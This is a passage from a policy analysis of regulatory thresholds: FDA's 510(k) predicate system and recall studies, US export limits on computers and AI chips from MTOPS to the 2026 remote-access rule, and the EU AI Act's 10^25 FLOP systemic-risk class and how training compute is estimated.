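The ASR XL was a class III device, so its clearance also depended on an exception in the 1976 law. Class III devices already on sale in 1976, and later ones substantially equivalent to them, could use the 510(k) route until FDA required premarket approval for that type of device. The exception was supposed to be temporary. In 1990 Congress ordered FDA to decide by December 1995 which of these types should stay in class III, and then to schedule the switch to premarket approval for those that did. FDA published a strategy in 1994 that covered 117 types but set no dates for finishing the work.

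According to GAO's 2009 report, FDA reviewed 342 class III submissions through the 510(k) route in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 and cleared 228 of them, or 67%. Over the same period it granted 170 original premarket approvals, a count that excludes supplements to earlier approvals. More new class III submissions therefore succeeded through the lighter 510(k) route than through premarket approval, the route Congress had intended for them.

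FDA cleared 90% of class I and II submissions but a smaller share of class III submissions. The 228 class III clearances were more likely than those in the lower classes to involve devices that are implanted, sustain life or pose a significant risk. They covered 24 types of device. By October 2008, FDA had moved four of these types to class II, and the other 20 could still use the 510(k) route.

GAO recommended that FDA promptly require premarket approval for each remaining type or move it to a lower class. The health department agreed, but FDA officials gave no timetable, and in a 2011 update GAO described progress as limited. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg counted 19 types still eligible for clearance by comparison in December 2012, including metal-on-metal hip implants. FDA required premarket approval for those implants in 2016, forty years after Congress created the exception.

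### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

Besides criticizing the delay, the Institute of Medicine concluded in its 2011 report that the 510(k) route lacked the legal basis to be a reliable check on the safety and effectiveness of class II devices, and that reform could not make it one. According to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011), its committee advised FDA to develop a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterward.

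The Institute of Medicine committee reasoned that equivalence to an earlier device is not evidence of safety. If the earlier device is dangerous or does not work, a new device can be equally bad and still be cleared. FDA wanted the program to ensure safety and encourage innovation, but the committee found that Congress had not designed it to do either.

FDA kept the route and argued in its 2014 guidance that safety and effectiveness underlie every equivalence decision, because reviewers rely partly on FDA's earlier determination that there was reasonable assurance of both for the predicate. This argument depends on the earlier determination being sound. FDA may have decided that a certain level of control was enough for a whole type of device without clinical evidence on the particular predicate.

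Studies of other chains suggest that the public evidence is often limited. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976, and FDA's database had no summary for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and none included clinical data. FDA may have had more evidence in its private files, but outside researchers could not check it.

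### Tracing predicates

Researchers usually study predicate creep by building a family tree of devices and comparing each device's technical features with those of its predecessors. This is probably the most accurate method, but it is slow and depends on details that manufacturers may not have published. It also works only for lists that add new items by comparing them with earlier ones, so studying growth in a watchlist or drug schedule requires other methods.

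Lefkovich and Rothenberg tried using product codes as a shortcut for finding changes in the da Vinci Si's family tree of earlier devices. The da Vinci Si is a system that lets surgeons operate through robotic arms. FDA assigns each product code to a group of devices with similar technology and the same intended use, so a new code in the tree may mark a significant change.

The researchers found 50 different devices in the da Vinci Si's ancestry, with 15 product codes. Because many devices shared predicates, the same 50 appeared 2,618 times in the full network. The ancestors included ordinary instruments for keyhole surgery, probes that freeze tissue and a positioning system that FDA grouped with operating tables. They concluded that manufacturers can make large jumps in complexity by combining several well-understood devices.

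Product codes are easier to compare than technical files, but a device can change considerably without changing code. A change of code also does not show that a device became more dangerous.

### Predicates and recalls

Recalls are a rough test of whether the choice of predicate affects safety. FDA numbers recalls in the opposite order from device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious kind and indicates a high probability of serious harm or death.

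Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, began with 156 devices that had been cleared through the 510(k) route and had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with its own class I recall. In a comparison with matched controls, devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

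*Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes a larger study that found a weaker relationship. The researchers used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these devices, 11.4% had a class I or II recall by the end of 2020. The probability of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices with three or more predicates under recall than for devices with none. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 15.8 points, and fewer than 300 devices had three or more such predicates.

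An increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates cited was also associated with a small rise, of 1.25 percentage points, in the risk of recall. But recalls were slightly less common when a device's newest predicate was older, perhaps because people have had more time to discover the faults of a device that has been on sale for longer. This is evidence against treating an old predicate as a warning sign in itself.

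Much of the gap between the two studies' results may exist because one covered only the most serious recalls, while the other included moderate ones and counted predicates that were under recall when the new device cited them. Neither study shows that a recalled predicate causes later failures. Manufacturers often cite their own earlier models, so two devices may share a factory or a faulty part, and some types of device are riskier than others. Even so, a recalled predicate seems a good reason for a reviewer to examine the new device more closely.

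### The case for the 510(k) route

Defenders of the route point to its speed, its cost and the small share of cleared devices that have serious recalls.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's target for decisions, fiscal 2009 | 90% within 90 days | 60% within 180 days | GAO |
| Average cost to FDA per review, fiscal 2005 | about $18,200 | about $870,000 | GAO |
| Standard application fee, fiscal 2009 | $3,693 | $200,725 | GAO |
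| New devices, 2008 to 2017 | 28,246 | 310 | Dubin and colleagues |
| Share recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% | Dubin and colleagues |
| Share with a class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% | Dubin and colleagues |

At those average costs, FDA would have spent about $11.5 billion instead of about $240 million if it had given all 13,199 class I and II submissions from fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the stricter review. The true difference would have been smaller, because a bone drill is easier to evaluate than a pacemaker. But FDA would still have needed far more money and staff, and many useful devices would have reached patients later.

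The recall rates in the table come from Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. Earlier research had made the 510(k) route look worse, partly because it examined only recalled devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes one such study, in which 80 of 113 serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). But about 99% of the devices in Dubin and colleagues' data were cleared that way, so they would account for most recalls even if each were fairly safe. After adjusting for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of a class I recall, compared with 510(k) devices.

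The figures show that most cleared devices avoid serious recalls, which weakens the case for abolishing the route altogether. They don't show that the lighter review makes devices safer, because devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, and FDA often monitors them more closely after they go on sale. The figures are also little help in judging whether a particular high-risk device, such as a metal hip, should have used the route.

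Pinar Karaca-Mandic, a researcher on the study of 35,176 devices, argues that the route encourages innovation and competition, but that FDA should give more guidance when a submission has features associated with recalls.

### FDA's changes to predicate choice

FDA has mostly used guidance to influence how manufacturers choose predicates. In 2014 it encouraged them to rely on a single predicate where possible, and to name a primary one and explain the others if they used several. It also stated that manufacturers do not meet the legal standard by using a "split predicate", which means matching the intended use of one device and the technology of another that has a different use. Manufacturers may still combine features from devices with the same intended use, as in the catheter example.

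In draft guidance from September 2023, FDA advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. In a related draft, it explained when it might need clinical data to decide whether a device is equivalent. Neither draft changed the statute, under which a recalled device can remain a predicate unless FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor who worked on the study of recalled predicates, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole would require Congress to act.

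FDA already gives manufacturers feedback before they apply, which can help them choose a predicate. Under draft commitments for 2028 to 2032, it would add a second, more focused round by the end of 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter For Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled* (2026).

Most medical devices that use AI also come through the 510(k) route, and many are for radiology. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 of them and found that 43, or 4.8%, had been recalled. Many AI devices are recent, so this rate cannot be compared directly with the 10.7% for 510(k) devices in general. Half of the recalls came within about 1.2 years of FDA's decision. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that recalls were uncommon and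 tended to come early, and that most involved products without clinical validation. Its proposed remedies include temporary clearances that expire unless the manufacturer provides confirming data.

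## US export limits on fast computers and AI chips

US export officials use a speed threshold, whereas FDA compares most new devices with older ones. A company needs a license to send a computer or chip above a certain speed to countries such as China. The Commerce Department sets that speed in regulations, often after a president has announced it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 and its 2018 replacement let the executive branch choose the threshold.

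Officials can change what companies may sell abroad by raising or lowering the threshold, changing the unit of measurement, or keeping both and granting licenses more or less readily. They have done all three since the early 1990s.

### The first unit

The first unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated a computer's score from the design of its processors, without running a test. Operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits counted for less. Extra processors raised the score a little less than proportionally. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) lists manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one Pentium III Xeon chip and 8,983 for a server with eight of them.

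McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give the successive limits.

| Announced | Limit for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
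| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Chips were doubling in power roughly every 18 months, which would have improved them only a hundredfold in that time. Servers with many processors probably explain part of the gap, but officials also chose to stop restricting more powerful types of machine.

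### Country tiers and the notice requirement

In 1996 the government began sorting countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan and Canada, and exporters needed no license.
- Tier 2 included South America and South Korea, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones.
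- Tier 4 included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and the government allowed almost no exports.

The separate limits in tier 3 worked only if exporters knew who their customers were. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Investigators also reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute. A distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a license.

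In November 1997 Congress set a speed threshold by statute for the first time in this dispute. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce or another designated agency, such as the Defense Department, objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to visit each computer after delivery.

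The president could raise the notice level, but had to justify the change to Congress and then wait 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

### The personal computers of 1999

The notice level had not changed since 1997, but by the fall of 1999 it covered personal computers sold in ordinary shops. Apple's Power Mac G4, with a 450-megahertz chip, scored 2,775 MTOPS, 39% above the notice level. A model in IBM's Aptiva line of home computers scored 2,130. Hoydysh (1999), in *Prepared Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, cited both machines on behalf of a coalition of computer companies.

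A company exporting one Power Mac to an office in Beijing therefore had to notify Commerce and wait up to ten days, and an official was then supposed to inspect the machine. If the buyer was military, the exporter needed a license. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said at least one American company had decided not to sell its fastest laptops and desktops in tier 3 countries.

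Inspectors were already spending much of their time on harmless customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999) counted 390 computers above the notice level sent to tier 3 countries in the law's first year, up from 279 in the previous calendar year. Officials visited 104 machines, more than half of them at utilities, communications companies and financial firms.

Reinsch (1999) told Congress in *High Performance Computer Export Policy* that exporters had sent about 2,500 notices. Officials turned 205 of these into license applications and denied nine, or fewer than one in 200 of all notices. The requirement may also have discouraged some suspicious buyers from ordering, and these figures would not count them.

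The notice level rose to 6,500 MTOPS in early 2000. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so that notice level would soon have covered ordinary machines too.

### From dangerous machines to controllable ones

The 1998 act required the president to justify a new limit by addressing whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers could have, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate.

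The White House's July 1999 report covered the first two subjects but not the third. The report concluded that computers at every speed had significant military uses, so the White House based the new limits on what was "widely available", without defining the phrase. GAO noticed that the limits closely matched servers that manufacturers expected to sell the following summer. A four-processor Pentium server would score 6,250 MTOPS and an eight-processor one 12,251, just below the new limits of 6,500 and 12,300.

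The threshold started as a proxy for military danger and became an estimate of what the government could keep out of foreign hands. Reinsch described the aim as determining "what we can realistically control". In the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), officials likewise justified a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS as realistic and enforceable because computers up to that speed were widely available.

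Even that was optimistic, because buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had used ordinary parts to build clusters that scored up to about 70,000 MTOPS. A limit on each machine could not prevent this, but the limit was not pointless, since experts told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would normally automate.

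The last increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, had the weakest justification. Officials predicted that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors in early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had relied on information from industry and had not done a formal study of foreign supply.

Defense officials told GAO that the market and the government's view of what it could control had determined the new limit. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. State Department officials accepted some of the criticism but argued that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control.

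### A new unit in 2006

By then almost nobody defended MTOPS. Cheap chips had become very good at operations on short numbers, which are useful for video and sound, and counting these operations could overstate a computer's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. MTOPS also did not distinguish ordinary machines from specialized supercomputers with vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

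The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The bureau is the part of Commerce that runs export controls, and the new formula came from an agreement among 40 countries that coordinate them. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

Adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × (speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (speed of other processors)

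The bureau set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), a measure that adjusts a computer's speed, in trillions of operations per second, for its type. A vector computer reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion, so an ordinary computer could be three times as fast before it needed a license.

For example, the bureau expected a dual-core Itanium chip to score 0.0384 WT. Twenty of them would have exceeded the limit.

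A change of unit makes it hard to tell whether a limit has become stricter, and there is no fixed conversion between the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS and the new one of 0.75 WT. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license, so the change loosened the controls considerably. The auditors could not establish why officials had chosen 0.75, because the agencies had not recorded how they reached it.

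The bureau also found old figures in its rules that it had forgotten. One provision on processing license applications still used 500 MTOPS, a figure from 1993 that officials had repeatedly overlooked when they raised the main limit. Another, for countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism, used 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. The bureau converted the 6 MTOPS figure to 0.00001 WT.

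### AI chips and the limits of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the bureau introduced export limits aimed at chips used to train and run AI models. Exporters needed a license to send a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a performance measure. The measure multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers used in those operations.

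The A100 from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, met both conditions. It could exchange 600 gigabytes per second and scored 4,992. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar change to the faster H100 and called the result the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both new chips without a license, because only chips that met both conditions needed one.

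Designing products to fit just below a limit is an ordinary response to a rule that anyone can check in advance. It can leave a cluster of products just below the limit, which statisticians can test for. The A800 showed that the condition on connection speed was easier to avoid than the one on processing power. A customer training a large model would lose some efficiency from the slower connections but could still use all of the chip's processing power.

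### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, dropped the condition on data exchange. It replaced the old test with two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

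The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. If a chip works with numbers of several lengths, the highest result applies. The second measure relates that score to the chip's size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ (chip area in square millimeters)

The performance density calculation includes only the chip area made with advanced transistors. A small chip with a high performance density can need a license even if its TPP is modest, because a customer might otherwise buy many small chips, each below the TPP limit, and combine them.

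In 2006 the bureau stopped counting operations on short numbers because including them overstated how useful a computer was for scientific work. AI models do most of their calculations with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the chip limits count these operations again.

The strictest category covers any data center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Companies could sometimes export chips in this second category after notifying the bureau.

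The A800, which Nvidia had designed to avoid the 2022 limits, exceeded both of the new ones. It can perform 156 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. Its area is 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Position under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
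| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Strictest category |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Strictest category |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both categories |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 line, and its density is below 3.2. The new measures had stopped one way around the limits, but Nvidia could still improve features they left out, such as memory. The H20 has a lot of fast memory, which helps when running a finished model rather than training one.

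### The January 2025 rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls from a group of countries to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and other approved buyers.

The rule also covered the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Exporters would need a license to send abroad the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for its most capable class of models.

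The control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and not to open models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Coverage therefore depended on this comparison as well as the numerical threshold, and the class could shrink whenever somebody released a better open model.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months but had no practical effect.

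### Licenses for the H20 and H200

The government changed its treatment of individual chips several times in 2025 without changing the 2023 thresholds. In April it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to send the H20 to China, even though the chip fell below the thresholds for both categories. The bureau can impose such a requirement by notifying a company. In July the government said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales.

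That December, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau had previously presumed it would deny license applications for these chips, but it now began reviewing them case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

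The H200 still needs a license because its TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800. The listed class stayed the same, so this was not scope drift in the strict sense, but being listed restricted sales much less than before. In nine months the government went from blocking a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to considering sales of one with a TPP of about 15,800.

Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the policy allows China to receive no more than half as many of the chips as Nvidia sells in the United States, and bars China from using them for military purposes. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a 25% tariff applies to chips that enter the United States on their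 way to foreign customers, which gives the government a share of the proceeds.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data center in another country without receiving a chip. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. It changed that position in November 2026, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes.

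Under the new rule, which took effect on November 19, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit partly addresses the old problem of clusters because it applies to combined computing power, which can include several linked data centers, instead of to each machine.

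The rule can also affect chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data center may need a license if it starts renting more capacity to the restricted companies. Existing operators have 90 days to obtain one. The bureau will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

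The bureau also announced a broad reading of an older control on chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the bureau believes this phrase has always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user of a data center. The bureau advised companies that had read the phrase more narrowly to report their violations.

WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That could help a company argue that the rule exceeds the bureau's authority. But Congress exempted export controls from the judicial review provisions that the Supreme Court relied on in *Loper Bright*, so a challenge would be difficult.

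The same rule formally repealed the January 2025 framework, including the control on model weights. It also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a license too, unless the buyer is approved. The rule is in force, but the public can comment on it until January 2027.

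### Security and sales

Supporters of tight limits argue that fast computers speed up weapons design and make it easier to hide. Countries that have tested nuclear weapons can use simulations to replace some of the live tests that outsiders would detect. In 2001 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers. A few months later the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

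Generous licensing can also make a strict limit ineffective. Bryen (1999), an opponent of loosening the rules, complained that the Commerce Department was approving machines of 36,000 MTOPS for China while the limit was around 7,000. In 2001 Commerce approved 15 of 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

Reinsch replied that American weapons designers had managed with computers below 1,000 MTOPS, and that software, experience and test data mattered more than speed. He also argued that exports brought in 50% to 60% of the industry's revenue and paid for research that the military relied on. He said foreign companies would supply any market that American companies stayed out of, and his department had found more than 120 computer manufacturers outside the United States.

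The commercial argument was weaker for the fastest machines. GAO found that American companies and their partners dominated that part of the market. China bought $780 million of US computers and components in 2004, only about 3% of US exports of those goods. After January 2002, American exporters also had a looser limit than competitors in other countries that coordinate export controls, where the limit stayed at 28,000 MTOPS. However, Reinsch had noted that many of those countries did little in practice to restrict such sales to China.

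Much more money is at stake with AI chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips by the end of 2025, at about $27,000 each. Those orders would be worth about $54 billion, although Nvidia had only about 700,000 of the chips in stock. Nvidia argues that blocking these sales helps its foreign competitors.

Reinsch's argument that officials cannot control something sold in thousands of shops applies less well to AI chips, because they are expensive and few companies design them. But buyers can still move them through other countries. The government cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason for the new license requirements on Indonesia and four other countries.

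## The European Union's class of AI models with systemic risk

The European Union (EU) also uses a threshold in computer operations, but it counts the operations used to train an AI model, not the number a chip can perform per second. Its AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model normally falls into the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

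The European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs the class through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The class is legally meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones, and such models are now trained with far more computation than when lawmakers chose the 10^25 figure. More models exceed that figure every year, so the class will keep growing unless the Commission changes the threshold.

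### Articles 51 and 52

The act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Under Article 51, such a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission can also add a model if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

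Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, so under Article 51 the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so they usually know before training whether they will exceed that threshold.

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, so a notification can arrive before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers are reasonably sure of the total one to three weeks before that run starts. Outside experts wrote the study for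 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as scores on standard tests or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of those scores. It cannot rely on safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks that the safeguards address. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the class, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

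The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters, or weights,
- the quality or size of the training data,
- the amount of computation used in training,
- the kinds of input the model accepts and output it produces,
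- its results on tests of capability, including how autonomous it is,
- its impact on the EU market, and
- its number of registered users.

Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A fairly small model could therefore fall into the class if it is very popular or unusually capable for its size.

Leaving the class later may be harder. Six months after a model is designated under Annex XIII, its developer can ask the Commission to reconsider if the developer has new reasons. The guidelines describe no similar review for models that entered the class through the presumption, whose developers argue against classification when they notify the Commission. An aging model could therefore stay in the class long after better models appear.

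Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold or add other measures of capability. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Growth of the class while the threshold stays at 10^25 is scope drift, but a change in its size that results from a delegated act would not be.

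### Which computation counts

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The act's preamble mentions the main training run, the creation of synthetic data (training data that AI models generate) and later fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the European Commission turned these examples into a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on this reading.

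| Developers count | Developers can leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Later fine-tuning | Experiments that only teach researchers how to train models better |
| Making private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Making synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose weights they merge into this one | Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate |

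If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100.

The exclusion for parent models could matter a great deal because of distillation, in which a developer trains a large model and uses its output to teach a smaller one. The smaller model can acquire much of the parent's ability while its own computation total stays below 10^25. The developer has to count the computation used to generate private training examples with the parent, but not the much larger amount that may have gone into training the parent.

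Erben and colleagues also disagree with the guidelines about merged models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total under the guidelines is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, for a total of 10^25, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could use their method to hide computation by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

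The Commission's method counts every operation equally, regardless of the bit length of the numbers involved. The US measure for AI chips does not, so there is no simple way to convert between the two.

The guidelines also affect how many models are counted. They treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model, so a company could release ten versions based on one run and have only one model in the class.

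A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much computation that was, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Few modifications are likely to need a third as much computation as the original model's training. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on the later training that improved the model's reasoning, which is a quarter of what it used on the earlier training. Another company could therefore make a comparable improvement to someone else's systemic-risk model without reaching the one-third threshold.

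### The lower threshold for general-purpose models

Only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk class. The act defines that term without a numerical threshold. The Commission's guidelines add one, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

The act's preamble suggests one billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. It had proposed a different value during a public consultation, but revised it after deciding that some of its small example models, built by academic and nonprofit groups for research, were not representative.

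The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is versatile enough. The Commission can change this threshold by issuing new guidelines, but it needs a delegated act to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

The act exempts developers who publish their models under a free and open license from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose model crosses the higher threshold can therefore lose it.

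### Estimating training computation

Developers can estimate the total from the chips they used or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training computation = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

For example, Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips typically reach 20% to 60% of their peak speed when training language models, because they often wait for data or for other calculations to finish. At 40% of peak speed, Meta's chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

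The other method requires only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

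6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model therefore used nearly four times the threshold. At the speed assumed above, Meta's chips would have needed about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider typical for leading models. Their more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation needed to process long texts, comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The short formula gives a result only about 6% lower. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should include only those.

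The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could honestly report 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that used 1.15 × 10^25, and so leave it out of the class. An error of that size would not change the classification of a model far above the threshold.

The estimates are harder to check because outsiders rarely know how many chips or tokens a company used. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report the results of both methods so that officials can look for discrepancies. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported computation, and protecting employees who reveal undeclared training runs.

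### A fixed number and a moving definition

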